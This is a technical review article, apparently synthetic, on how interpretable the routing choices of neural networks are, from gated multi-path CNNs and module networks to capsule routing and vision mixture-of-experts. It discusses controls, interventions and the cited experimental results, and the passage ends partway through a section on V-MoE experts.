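# Is Input-Dependent Routing Interpretable? What a Network's Module Choices Reveal About the Images It Processes

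## How a network routes its inputs, and what a route could explain

Input-dependent routing sends different inputs through different parts of a neural network. An ordinary image classifier runs every image through the same operations in the same order. A routed network contains modules, such as small multilayer networks or transformer blocks, and computes from each input which of them to use, or in what proportion. Engineers mostly do this to save computation, since a network can then have many parameters but use only a few of them on any one input. The routing choices can also be recorded and compared with the images to try to interpret them. Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional computation in neural networks*, a tutorial on such designs, write that plotting routing decisions almost always gives valuable insight into a network's predictions. They add that the field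 lacks principled benchmarks for analysing the plots.

*End-to-end Data-Dependent Routing in Multi-Path Neural Networks* (Tissera, Wijesinghe and colleagues, 2021) compares how a network routes three photographs. The network consists of two image classifiers of the same design, placed side by side, connected at several depths, and trained together on 100 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At each connection, the network uses the image to compute a gate, a pair of numbers adding up to one that sets how the output of one path is split between the next stages of both. The photographs show a hummingbird against green grass, a hummingbird against blue sky, and an electric ray in blue water. An early gate gives the two blue pictures similar splits, although one shows a bird and the other a fish, and gives the hummingbird on green a different one. A much deeper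 gate gives the two hummingbirds similar splits and the ray a different one.

To find out what the gates respond to, Tissera and colleagues collected the ten validation images that scored highest and the ten that scored lowest on each gate. They also adjusted a random image step by step to raise the gate's score. The early gate responded to blue. Three deeper ones responded to the body patterns of snakes, to the poses and patterns of birds, and to animals with a raised upper body. Images of white sharks, which mostly show blue water, scored high on the blue gate, while scores for hummingbirds, scorpions and sea snakes were spread evenly across its range.

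The gates therefore vary with something in the images, but the experiment doesn't show that the network recognised the hummingbirds by their shape and ignored the sky. Tissera and colleagues never overrode a gate to see whether the network's answer changed. Their gates are soft, so both paths run on every image and only the mixture varies. Each gate also works from averages over the whole image, so it receives information about how much blue there is but not where it is.

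One comparison suggests that the gates improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a two-path network with gates misclassified 7.03% of the images, against 7.89% for a network of the same size whose mixing weights stayed fixed from image to image. These rates are averages over thousands of pictures, so they don't show whether the blue gate affects the answer for any single bird. Ideally, a route would show what the picture contains, where it is, and which part of it the network's answer depended on, but it is unclear how much of this a route reveals.

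### From a patch to an expert

Every part of the hummingbird network stays active, but in *Deciding How to Decide*, McGill and Perona (2017) built networks that use only some of their branches for each image. At each junction, the image follows the branch with the highest score, and the other branches stay idle. After training on a mixture of handwritten digits and photographs, layers and branches had specialised in different categories of image.

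Both designs route the image as a whole. A vision transformer can route parts of an image separately, because it cuts the image into a grid of small squares, called patches, and represents each patch as a vector, called a token. (In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word.) The tokens go through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention step, which passes information between tokens, followed by a small multilayer network, which processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, some blocks have several of these small networks, called experts, in parallel. A router, which is a small learned function, scores the experts for each token and picks the few that will process it.

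Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*, built large image classifiers on this plan, with 32 experts in a layer. Daxberger, Weers and colleagues (2023), in *Mobile V-MoEs*, kept the experts but sent whole images to them, to suit devices with little computing power. A route in such a network cannot separate a bird from its background, because both go to the same experts. Most work on mixture-of-experts models concerns text. *MoE-ViE* (2026) reports that the approach has been very successful in large language models, but that earlier vision encoders of this type had not matched the best ordinary ones. Much of the evidence about routes therefore has to come from language models.

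Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, wrote the layer as a weighted sum, and later work has kept the form:

y = g₁(x)·E₁(x) + g₂(x)·E₂(x) + … + gₙ(x)·Eₙ(x)

Here x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i for that token, and gᵢ(x) is the gate weight, the number by which the layer multiplies that output before adding it to the rest. For most experts the gate weight is zero and the layer skips them, which saves computation. In a transformer, the block then adds the sum y to the vector that came in, so the experts modify the token's vector rather than replace it.

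The router multiplies x by a learned matrix to get one score per expert. The softmax function then turns these scores into gate weights, which are positive and add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If three experts score 2, 1 and 0, the powers are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which total 11.107, so the gate weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Top-k routing sends the token only to the k experts with the highest scores. With k = 1, only the first expert runs, and the layer's output is 0.665·E₁(x).

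The order of the two steps affects training. Shazeer and colleagues dropped the low scores first and applied the softmax to the rest. With k = 1, the one remaining score always gets a gate weight of 1, so a small change in the router does not change the output, and training cannot improve the router. Riquelme and colleagues applied the softmax first and then dropped the low scores. This keeps the 0.665 as the gate weight and let them train with a single expert per token.

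A routing map, a common way to display routes, colours each patch of an image by the module or path it went to. It doesn't show the gate weights. A patch with scores of 0.1, 0 and 0 gets the same colour as the patch in the worked example, even though its gate weight is only 0.356 and the choice was close to a three-way tie. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) found that the top expert's average gate weight never exceeded 0.5 in three models that handle images and text together, and that image patches generally spread their weight more evenly than text did. A map coloured by the top expert alone would leave out much of what the expert layers in those models computed.

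Some designs do not allow a simple map from inputs to experts. *Routers in Vision Mixture of Experts* (2024) compares the usual hard assignment with a soft one, in which each expert receives weighted blends of the tokens. The soft models generally did better with the same computing budget, but their routes are harder to interpret.

### Load balancing

A router left to itself tends to play favourites. Shazeer and colleagues observed that it settles on the same few experts, and that the imbalance feeds itself: the favoured experts get more training, so they improve faster, so the router picks them more. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a training penalty that pushes the router to use all experts about equally. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, use this version:

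loss = α · n · (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in a training batch that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average softmax share that expert i gets over the same tokens. If three experts are used equally, each product fᵢPᵢ is 1/9, the sum is 1/3, and multiplying by n = 3 gives 1. If every token goes to one expert with a softmax share of 1, the result is 3. The factor α sets the weight of the penalty. Fedus and colleagues chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering with the main task.

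The load-balancing penalty does not depend on what the tokens show. Suppose half of all patches in the training pictures are sky and the layer has four experts. Equal use means that no expert takes more than a quarter of the patches, so sky has to be spread over at least two of them. Two identical-looking stretches of sky can then have different colours on the routing map just because the experts must be used equally. Rare content, by contrast, has to share an expert with something else. Consistent with this, *RouterInterp* (2026), which generates descriptions of experts automatically, found that experts often respond to several unrelated features, so their descriptions become lists joined by "or". Whether load balancing causes such patterns is still an open question.

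*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) proves for a simplified model that a router trained to balance its load learns to ignore any component that all the tokens' vectors share. If every patch in a batch comes from an underwater scene, that component would roughly correspond to "underwater", and the router would stop using it.

### Routing choices and attention weights

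People often plot attention weights over an image too, and these plots look like plots of routing choices but show different things. An attention weight measures how much information one token receives from another. For example, the patch with the beak may receive a lot from the patch with the eye and little from the sky. A routing choice determines which function the layer applies to a token. Fedus and colleagues describe the expert layer as processing each token independently, so at that step the beak patch receives no information from its neighbours.

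Attention and routing steps alternate, which makes it harder to infer from a route what a region of the image contains. After a few rounds of attention, the vector at a sky patch also holds information about a bird elsewhere in the image, and the next router receives that vector rather than the original pixels. Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" into an everyday sentence and into a programming context, then compared the experts it activated in a language model. The two sets overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. If image models behave the same way, a routing map from a deep layer colours each position according to a vector that also holds information about other positions.

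### Three claims and their controls

A router has a clear advantage over most tools for explaining networks. Those tools use a separate procedure to examine a finished network and estimate what mattered. A router is part of the computation, so a log of its choices accurately records what ran. But Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* that building in a structure to measure contributions does not guarantee that the measured contributions are meaningful, since the values may encode spurious correlations. A faithful explanation describes what produced the output, not only what looks plausible to people. A routing log does not meet that standard until someone shows that a different route would have changed the output.

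Three claims about routes are easy to run together:

1. Inputs with the same route share content.
2. The route carries information about the image.
3. Changing the route changes the decision.

A route can carry a lot of information about an image even if no person could see that information in it and the route has no effect on the network's answer. Separate tests are therefore needed for whether a route carries information, whether people can interpret it, and whether it affects the answer.

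The easiest claim to support is that inputs with the same route share content, but this can be true even if the router has learned nothing. As Wang and colleagues point out, a router that multiplies a vector by a matrix must give similar vectors similar scores. Two patches of clear sky have almost the same pixels, so their initial vectors are almost the same apart from the position signal, and even a random router would tend to send them to the same expert. The control is to run the same analysis on an untrained network and count only the excess over that baseline as learned. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) reports a related comparison for text, in which a frozen router sorted web documents much as a learned one did. The paper interprets this as a sign of weak specialisation by topic.

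Another control shuffles the assignments among the patches while keeping the number that each expert receives. If 60% of all patches are background, an expert that takes patches at random will also receive about 60% background, and a gallery of its patches will make it look like a background specialist. Shuffling reveals this because the gallery will look much the same afterwards. The control is lenient, however, because neighbouring patches resemble each other in almost any photograph. Shuffling destroys that smoothness while an untrained network preserves it, so a map that beats shuffled assignments may still be no better than an untrained network's. Some trained routers might not beat even shuffled assignments. *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021) concluded that the router of a Switch Transformer behaved like random routing, with or without the load-balancing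 loss.

To test whether the route carries information about the image, one trains a separate model, a decoder, to rebuild the image or name what is in it from the routes alone. Its score is then compared with that of a decoder given shuffled routes. A single top-1 choice among 32 experts holds at most 5 bits (2⁵ = 32), but a path, the ordered list of modules that a token passes through, can hold more because it combines choices from successive layers. Working with text, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from expert choices alone. That accuracy depended partly on the decoder, since a simpler one that took each token's route by itself reached 63.1%. Successful decoding would not show that the network relies on the information. For example, the blue gate might let a decoder guess "sea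 or sky" quite well even if the network's answer never depended on blue.

Only an intervention can show that changing the route changes the decision. Ablation removes a module or a route to measure how the output changes. Forced routing overrides the router and sends the input to a module the experimenter chooses. Either may have no effect. *Router Drift Control* (2026) gives an example in which two routes differ in one expert but produce identical layer outputs, because the two experts have equal gate weight and compute the same thing for that token.

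If overriding a route changes the model's answer, that change should be compared with the effect of a random route. Any override gives later layers vectors that may be unlike those they received in training, and this alone can make the answer worse, whatever the route meant. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) compared each token's actual route with an alternative that had the same number of experts and was matched for load, and measured how poorly each fitted the token. The alternative did worse in all 18 comparisons, by a median factor of 1.28, though by barely 1% in the closest case. This is decent evidence that the routers matched tokens to experts rather than assigning them arbitrarily, but it measures fit within a layer, not the effect on the model's answer. Riquelme and colleagues tested something closer to that effect by replacing one trained router at a time with a random one.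 Their image classifier was robust to this in early layers and more sensitive to it in the last ones.

The missing experiment for the hummingbird on blue is to set the early gate to the value it took for the hummingbird on green, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the network still classifies the image as a hummingbird. The test can then be repeated with gate values from randomly drawn images. If the classification stays the same each time, with similar confidence, the gate's value reflected the background but did not affect the classification. Tying a decision to a region requires a network that routes patches. The experiment would override the routes of the bird's patches, then those of an equal number of background patches, and compare how much each change impairs classification.

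## Early designs with readable routes: module networks and capsule networks

The gates in the hummingbird network have no names, so Tissera and colleagues had to work out afterwards what each one responded to. Two earlier designs were meant to avoid this by fixing in advance what a route should mean. In a module network, each module is named after a step in answering a question, such as finding dogs or counting them. In a capsule network, the routes are meant to connect the parts of an object to the whole.

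### A question as a chain of modules

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, assembled a new network for every question about an image, using a shared stock of modules. A standard grammar parser reduces the question to its main terms, and fixed rules turn the terms into a layout. "Is there a red shape above a circle?" becomes five modules:

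1. An "attend" module labelled *red* scans the picture and produces a heat map with high values where something is red.
2. A second attend module, labelled *circle*, produces a heat map of the circles.
3. A "re-attend" module labelled *above* takes the circle map and shifts its high values upward.
4. A "combine" module labelled *and* keeps the places that are high in both the red map and the shifted map.
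5. A "measure" module labelled *is* turns the combined map into a yes or a no.

The layout depends only on the wording of the question. The same question about two images takes the same route, so the route carries no information about the images. Any such information is in the heat maps the modules pass along.

The labels don't determine what the modules do either. Andreas and colleagues stress that the labels are a notational convenience. Nobody programs the *cat* module to recognise cats, and it learns whatever helps the whole network answer correctly. Reuse pushes it to specialise, since the same module has to help answer both "where is the cat?" and "what colour is the cat?".

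On synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, the assembled networks answered 90.6% of yes/no questions correctly, against 65.3% for a network without modules and 63.0% for always guessing the more common answer. On photographs, the modules alone reached 42.7%, less than the 48.8% of a recurrent network that read only the question. The full system reached 54.8% because it averaged the modules' answer with that of a separate question-only network. That second network could answer "brown" when asked the colour of a bear, whatever the photograph showed, and the heat maps would not show its influence.

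### Swapping one module

*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) replaced the parser with a learned program generator and gave all the modules the same generic design. The system was tested on CLEVR, a set of artificial scenes with coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders. For "Are there more cubes than yellow things?", one branch of the program filters the scene for cubes and counts them, another does the same for yellow things, and a last module compares the counts. With 18,000 example programs for training, the system answered 95.4% of questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people.

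The generic design made the steps harder to read because its modules pass on a stack of 128 feature maps instead of a single heat map. To find the regions that affected the answer, Johnson and colleagues calculated how strongly the answer scores depended on each position in the final feature maps. They compared questions whose programs differed in one module. In one scene, the answer to "What shape is the purple thing?" was "cube". Replacing *purple* with *blue* changed the answer to "sphere", and the highlighted region changed too. Replacing *right* with *left* in a question about a red object beside the blue one changed the answer from "sphere" to "cube".

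In another scene, the system counted three cyan things to the right of a gray cube and two to the left of a small cube. It counted one when the two conditions were joined by *and*. It counted four when they were joined by *or*, which matches the other counts, since 3 + 2 − 1 = 4.

This is close to the experiment missing for the hummingbird network. The picture stays the same, one module changes, and the answer changes as you would expect from the module's name. This is good evidence that the choice of module affects the output, but it consists of a few selected examples, and the highlighted regions come from a gradient calculation that would work on many networks without modules. A correct final answer also doesn't show what each module in the chain did.

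Another experiment by Johnson and colleagues shows how a module could learn to detect something other than what its name says. They trained the system on scenes in which cubes were only gray, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders were only red, green, purple or cyan. When they swapped the two palettes, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 73.7%. They explain that if a model never sees a red cube, nothing in its training pushes it to learn that "red" refers to colour rather than shape. A module labelled *red* might therefore partly detect cylinders, and ordinary test scores would not reveal it.

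Readers could trace some mistakes to the program without knowing what happened inside the modules. One long question asked whether the matte blocks in front of a yellow cylinder outnumbered the red rubber spheres to the left of a large red cylinder. A system trained only on short questions answered "no" instead of "yes" because its program left out the spheres and compared the number of blocks with the number of large red cylinders.

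### Module names and module behaviour

Earlier researchers had mostly judged the modules by looking at a few examples. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) measured whether each module did the job its name describes. In their visual task, the network is given two photographs and a sentence and decides whether the sentence is true. For "All the dogs are black", the program finds and counts the dogs, filters for the black ones and counts those, then checks whether the two counts are equal. An object detector first proposes boxes around objects in the photographs. The find and filter modules then assign each box a probability, so a person can check every step.

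For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module ought to select. A proposed box matched a drawn one if their overlap exceeded half of the total area they covered. A module counted as selecting a box if it gave the box a probability above 0.5. Subramanian and colleagues calculated precision (the share of selected boxes that were right), recall (the share of right boxes that the module selected) and F1, which combines the two and is high only if both are. They supplied the correct program each time, so parsing errors could not lower the score. The detector sometimes proposed no suitable box, which limited F1 to at most 0.89.

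The first version they tested judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, close to the 71.7% for a similar model without modules. The modular version's F1 was 0.11. In the dog example, a basic module network correctly answered "false", but its find module missed one of the dogs. The network had merged finding and filtering into a single step.

Three changes to the design and the training helped:

| Version | Sentences judged correctly | Module F1 |
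|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting by adding up box probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counting with a correction for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Same, with each word taken out of context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Same, with pretrained find and filter modules instead | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Same, with both | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The first change was a simpler counting module. The flexible module had access to the boxes' visual features, so it could learn to find objects itself, which left the find module with little useful feedback. Simply summing the box probabilities prevents this but introduces new errors. For example, twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to a count of one even if none contains the object. The version with the overlap correction ignores such boxes and still has no access to the visual features.

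Subramanian and colleagues also pretrained the find and filter modules on a different dataset that came with labelled boxes. Their remaining change was to encode words with the rest of the sentence blanked out. Otherwise, the language encoder mixes information between words, so the vector for "llamas" can also contain "eating". In one example, the find module selected none of the llamas, presumably because it was in effect searching for llamas that were eating. With the other words blanked out, it selected the right boxes.

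Even the best score is about half the possible maximum. Some of the gap probably comes from poor recognition rather than a misleading name. The average score was 0.71 for finding dogs but 0.05 for safety pins. A module named for safety pins can respond to them and still miss most of them. Grass and water scored low partly because they are hard to draw a box around.

On the photographs, the more faithful networks did not generalise better to new kinds of programs, and the least faithful one tended to do best. In a related test on text, by contrast, training the modules on their intermediate outputs raised the score on unseen operations from 32.3 to 78.3. For images at least, training on correct answers seems to do little to make the modules' behaviour match their names. The survey *Vision-Language Pre-training* (2022) notes that research on module networks had become less popular by then.

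### Routing by agreement

A module network gets its route from the question, but a capsule network computes its route from the image. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) defines a capsule as a group of neurons whose joint output is a vector. The vector's length, which is always below 1, represents the probability that a certain thing is present, and its direction represents that thing's properties, such as position, size and slant. The paper's network for handwritten digits has 1,152 low-level capsules and ten high-level ones, one per digit.

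The routing between the two layers is a loop:

1. Each lower capsule i predicts the output of each higher capsule j by multiplying its own vector uᵢ by a learned matrix: ûⱼᵢ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ.
2. Each pair has a score bᵢⱼ, which starts at zero. A softmax over the higher capsules turns the scores into coupling coefficients cᵢⱼ, so the couplings of each lower capsule add up to one.
3. Each higher capsule adds up the predictions, weighted by the couplings: sⱼ = c₁ⱼûⱼ₁ + c₂ⱼûⱼ₂ + …
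4. A squashing function keeps the direction of sⱼ but shrinks its length L to L²/(1 + L²). The result is the capsule's output, vⱼ.
5. The score bᵢⱼ increases by the scalar product of vⱼ and ûⱼᵢ, which is large if the prediction points the same way as the output. The loop then returns to step 2.

Suppose two lower capsules both predict the vector (1, 0) for a higher capsule A, but for capsule B one predicts (1, 0) and the other (−1, 0). All couplings start at 0.5. The weighted sum for A is (1, 0), which squashing shortens to (0.5, 0), while the predictions for B cancel out. The update therefore raises the scores for A by 0.5 and leaves those for B at zero, so the couplings to A rise to 0.62. Because the predictions for A agree, its couplings reach 0.75 after another round and its output grows from 0.5 to 0.69, while the output of B stays at zero.

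Sabour and colleagues recommended three rounds of routing and observed that the scores barely changed by the fifth. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) proves that the loop converges, but the proof doesn't establish what the final couplings mean.

Sabour and colleagues interpret the couplings as a parse tree, like the diagrams that break a sentence into phrases and words. In this tree, routing assigns each active capsule to a parent in the layer above, as a part to a whole. A capsule for a loop might couple to the capsule for 8 in one image and to the capsule for 6 in another. If this worked, the couplings would show which parts of an image the network had grouped into each object. However, the couplings are soft, so each lower capsule sends some of its output to every parent. The digit network also has only one routed pair of layers, so its tree can have only one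 level of branches.

### Two digits on top of each other

Sabour and colleagues tested a capsule network on pairs of overlapping handwritten digits from different classes, with the boxes around the digits overlapping by 80% on average. The network misclassified 5.2% of the pairs, compared with 8.1% for an ordinary convolutional network with twice as many parameters. With only one round of routing, in which all the couplings stay equal, the capsule network's error was 7.5%, so the extra rounds improved its accuracy.

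Sabour and colleagues also trained a decoder, a small network that draws a digit from the 16 numbers in one digit capsule. They decoded the two capsules with the longest vectors one at a time. The decoder drew each digit in roughly its original position and style, and assigned pixels to both digits where their strokes crossed. As a control, they decoded capsules for digits that were not in the image. The decoder could not draw a 7 from an image of a 5 and a 0, and it did not draw a 0 from an image of an 8 and a 1, although the 8 contains a loop.

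The digit capsules clearly held separate descriptions of the two overlapping shapes, but it is less clear that the routes separated them. The decoder works from the capsule vectors, not the couplings, whereas later work tried to rebuild images from their routes alone. The unmixed digits were also the training targets, so the network was trained directly to separate them. It would be useful to compare these reconstructions with those from a network whose couplings stay equal.

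### Looking for the tree

Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested the parse-tree idea directly, using 121 architectures with up to eight routing layers. They reasoned that if the idea holds, couplings should vary with the content of the image, because different images contain different parts. A capsule's length should also stay the same when the digit is only tilted or shifted, because the same digit is still present.

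To test the first prediction, they compared the variation of the couplings with that of an ideal router, which sends each capsule's output to exactly one target per image and uses all targets equally often. With ten targets, an ideal coupling is 1 for a tenth of the images and 0 for the rest, so its standard deviation is 0.3. They divided the actual standard deviation by the ideal one, so a score of 0 means the couplings never change. A network with four routing layers, trained on digits, scored 0.30, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.38. Multiplying each score by the number of working capsules in the next layer gives 4.5, 1.7, 1.8 and 3.8 effective targets.

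Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that the routing in the middle layers is almost static. This is slightly overstated, since by the first measure those layers varied about as much as the first layer. They had few effective targets largely because few capsules there still worked. In the fourth capsule layer, 63% were dead, meaning they gave almost no output for any image. During training, the learning signal for a capsule's weights shrinks with its output, and the signal for its output shrinks with its weights, so a capsule near zero stays there. About six working capsules remained in that layer, too few to give each of the ten digits its own.

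The second prediction failed more clearly. The further digits were rotated, sheared, scaled or shifted, the less the capsule lengths matched those for the original image. The same happened in Sabour and colleagues' original design. In the first layer of the deeper network, all 16 capsules were active for every image, although a capsule that represents a part should be inactive when that part is missing.

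Sabour and colleagues had reported that their capsule network classified 79% of distorted digits correctly, against 66% for a convolutional network. Mitterreiter and colleagues found that this robustness does not depend on routing by agreement. They retrained their 21 best networks for distorted digits with all couplings fixed at the same value, and every one improved. The best result rose from 88% to 92%. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, routing by agreement did better than fixed couplings in 19 of 21 networks and tied in two, although the paper's main text cites both datasets as favouring fixed couplings. Some of the deeper networks failed almost completely without routing by agreement, so it can evidently help a network learn even where no tree appears. Because these comparisons use separately trained networks, they don't show how much any one network's answer depends on its couplings.

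### Attempts to repair the tree

Mitterreiter and colleagues mainly tested the original routing algorithm and acknowledge that they could not cover every variant, but they expect similar trouble wherever a softmax sets the couplings. Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022) tried to make the trees more readable in *REM*. They rounded the couplings of a trained digit network to a few levels and counted the distinct patterns that led to the predicted digit. For 10,000 test images they found 8,147 patterns, far too many to interpret.

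They also measured the entropy of the patterns within each predicted digit, which would be about 10 bits if each of roughly a thousand images had a different pattern. After one pass through the training data, the network classified 97.5% of the digits correctly and the entropy was 1.8 bits, because the couplings were still nearly equal. After full training, accuracy was 99.6% and the entropy was 9.4 bits, so the couplings had become harder to read as the network improved.

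Renzulli and colleagues prune the network, setting unneeded weights to zero so that the couplings fluctuate less. They report that this produces stable trees with no loss of performance. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) uses the same entropy measure and also equates having fewer distinct trees with having simpler trees.

Mitterreiter and colleagues treat couplings that hardly vary as a failure, while Renzulli and colleagues aim for couplings that recur from image to image. If every 7 produced the same tree of couplings, the tree could show which capsules the network uses for 7s, but it would add nothing to the classification "7" for a single image. A tree of parts should change when a part changes and stay the same when the digit only tilts. Neither group's measure tests for both, which would require images with labelled parts.

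It is still an open question whether deeper capsule networks can form parse trees. *ParseCaps* (2024), which proposes a capsule network for medical images, points out that most capsule networks with parse trees are shallow. Deeper ones rely on convolutional layers that disrupt the tree.

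## Vision mixture-of-experts: which patches are processed and which experts receive them

Vision mixture-of-experts models route more selectively than capsule networks, because they send each patch to only one or two experts. The usual reference point is V-MoE, the image classifier that Riquelme and colleagues built with 32 experts in a layer. Researchers can plot which patches its experts processed and which experts received each patch, but these plots may not show what matters in the image or what each expert specializes in.

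### Close calls in the router

V-MoE computes its gate weights with this function:

g(x) = top-k(softmax(Wx + ε))

This is the softmax and top-k selection described earlier, with W as the router's learned matrix. The new term, ε, is random noise that the router adds to each expert's score, with a standard deviation of 1/E for E experts.

Riquelme and colleagues added the noise because it improved performance, but it also gives a rough test of how easily routing decisions change. With 32 experts, its standard deviation is only about 0.03. It still changed about 15% of routing decisions in the earlier layers and 2 to 3% in the deeper ones, so the decisions it changed must have been close.

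The gate weights follow the same pattern. In the lower layers, a patch's two experts had similar and usually low weights, which Riquelme and colleagues interpret as a sign that the router barely distinguished between experts. Towards the end of the network, the first expert's weight approached 1 and the second's approached 0. A map that colours each patch by its top expert would therefore leave out roughly half of the experts' contribution in an early layer, but very little in a late one.

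### A limited number of places

Each expert has a fixed number of places for patches, because hardware handles blocks of constant size more efficiently. The number is:

places per expert = round(kNPC/E)

N is the number of images the model processes in one batch, P is the number of patches per image, and C is the capacity ratio. With C = 1, there are as many places as assignments. Riquelme and colleagues trained with a ratio of 1.05, which gives about 5% more places than assignments, but lowering the ratio after training can save computation.

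A batch of 32 images with 256 patches each, and two experts per patch, produces 16,384 assignments. With 32 experts and a ratio of 0.2, the formula gives 2 × 32 × 256 × 0.2 / 32 = 102.4, so each expert has 102 places. The layer therefore has 3,264 places, enough for about a fifth of the assignments.

The layer skips any assignment to an expert that is already full. If a patch gets no place with any expert, its vector passes through the expert layer unchanged. Under the original rule, the layer goes through the patches in stored order and assigns each one to its chosen expert if that expert has room. It handles all the first choices before any second choices.

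Batch Prioritized Routing instead ranks every patch in the batch by its largest gate weight and assigns the highest-ranked patches first. Suppose one patch has weights of 0.7 and 0.2 for its two experts, and another has 0.5 and 0.4. The layer tries to assign the first patch to its 0.7 expert, then the second patch to its 0.5 expert, and then each patch to its lower-weighted expert in the same order. This works on a model trained with the original rule. Riquelme and colleagues also tried learning a separate priority score, but found it hard to outperform the largest gate weight.

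They illustrate the method with photographs in which white squares mark the patches that the first expert layer skipped. The layer skips more patches as its capacity shrinks. Their intuition is that the model can discard most background patches and use its experts on the relevant objects. They report that the model stays competitive with an ordinary vision transformer while processing 15 to 30% of the tokens.

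### Are the kept patches the ones that matter?

Comparing the two rules gives causal support for this idea, because the trained model and the number of places are the same and only the order in which patches are given places differs. At low capacity, accuracy falls steeply under the original rule and much more slowly under the priority rule, so it matters which patches get the places.

One of the larger expert models reached a precision of 60.6% at full capacity on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million loosely labelled images. Precision here is the share of images whose top prediction is a correct label. With half the capacity and priority routing, precision was 59.4%. The ordinary transformer reached 56.7%, so the expert model could lose almost four points and still be competitive by that comparison.

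In a smaller model fine-tuned on ImageNet, reducing the capacity ratio to 0.1 cut accuracy from 77.4% to 68.6%. Priority routing during both training stages raised it only to 71.8%. At that capacity, the experts were evidently skipping patches needed for classification.

The figure of 15 to 30% also needs care, because it equates the capacity ratio with the share of patches the experts process. With two experts per patch, the 3,264 places in the example could serve the first choices of up to 40% of the 8,192 patches, so a ratio of 0.2 doesn't mean that the experts process only a fifth of them.

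The ranking does not measure importance directly. Riquelme and colleagues explain in their original paper that the router's outputs mainly encode how well a patch matches an expert, rather than how much the patch matters for the classification. Their 2022 summary is less cautious and describes the model as learning to sort tokens by an importance score. Whether a patch is processed also depends on whether its expert has room. A patch of sky with a gate weight of 0.6 can be left out because 102 higher-ranked patches were assigned to the same expert, while a patch with a weight of 0.3 is processed by an expert in less demand.

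Patches also compete across the whole batch, so the result for one image depends on the others. An image run alone at the same ratio would have three places per expert, or 96 in total. In the batch of 32, it could fill as many as 512 places or none, depending on how its gate weights compare with those of the other images. The same photograph could therefore produce different maps in different batches, and anyone using a map to explain a single classification would have to hold the rest of the batch fixed.

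A skipped patch is still part of the computation. Attention still passes its information to other patches, and in the models with experts in every second block, the ordinary blocks in between process it as usual. Each expert layer also ranks the patches separately, so a patch that is white in a picture of the first layer may be processed by an expert in a later one. If accuracy stays high, the network could do without the experts' work on the skipped patches in those layers, but it may still have relied on what the patches showed.

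The comparison with the original rule also has a weakness. Riquelme and colleagues say this rule effectively discards patches at random. But if the stored order runs image by image, the first choices from about 13 of the 32 images would fill all the places in the example, and the other 19 images would get almost no expert processing. Some of the advantage of priority routing could then come from spreading the places over more images. A better test of the maps would give every image the same number of places and compare the highest-ranked patches with randomly chosen patches from the same image.

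### Computation maps and eye fixations

In an earlier design, the network varies how many layers process each region, rather than which expert does. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (Figurnov, Collins and colleagues, 2016) uses a convolutional network made of four blocks, each containing a series of units that refine the image's features. After each unit, the network computes a halting score between 0 and 1 for every position. Once a position's scores add up to 1, the remaining units in that block skip it.

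The computation map shows the ponder cost, which is the number of units used plus a remainder. If the first three scores add up to 0.4 and the fourth unit takes the sum past 1, the remainder is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the cost is 4.6. Training penalises the total cost, so the network learns to use more units only where they reduce its errors enough to offset the penalty.

For an example photograph, the first block's map followed low-level features, while the last two blocks' maps came closer to locating the object. In detecting objects in everyday photographs, the adaptive network had an average precision of 29.0, compared with 29.2 for the full network, and its feature extractor used 72% as much computation as the full network's. For classification, Figurnov and colleagues also trained networks that used the same average number of units everywhere. The adaptive network did better than these on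 images of higher resolution than those in training, which suggests that it put the extra computation in useful places.

They then compared the maps with recordings of where 24 people looked in photographs and other pictures. They scored each map by how well it separated the places people looked at from other places, with 50 for chance and 100 for perfect separation. People tend to look at the middle of a picture whatever it shows, so a map that only favoured the centre scored 83.4. Adding the network's computation maps to that centre map raised the score to 84.6 for a network trained on classification and 84.7 for one trained on object detection.

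Figurnov and colleagues, who hadn't trained the network on eye movements, call the correlation surprisingly good. But most of the score came from the centre map, and they tuned the blurring and the mixture of the two maps on other recordings from the same collection. The improvement of just over one point suggests some overlap between where people look and where the network computes, but it doesn't establish that those regions determined the network's answer.

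### Experts and classes at different depths

To find out what the experts in V-MoE receive, Riquelme and colleagues ran ImageNet photographs through a model with 16 expert layers. For each layer, they drew a heat map with a column for each of the 32 experts and a row for each of the 1,000 classes. Each cell shows the expert's average gate weight for patches from images of that class.

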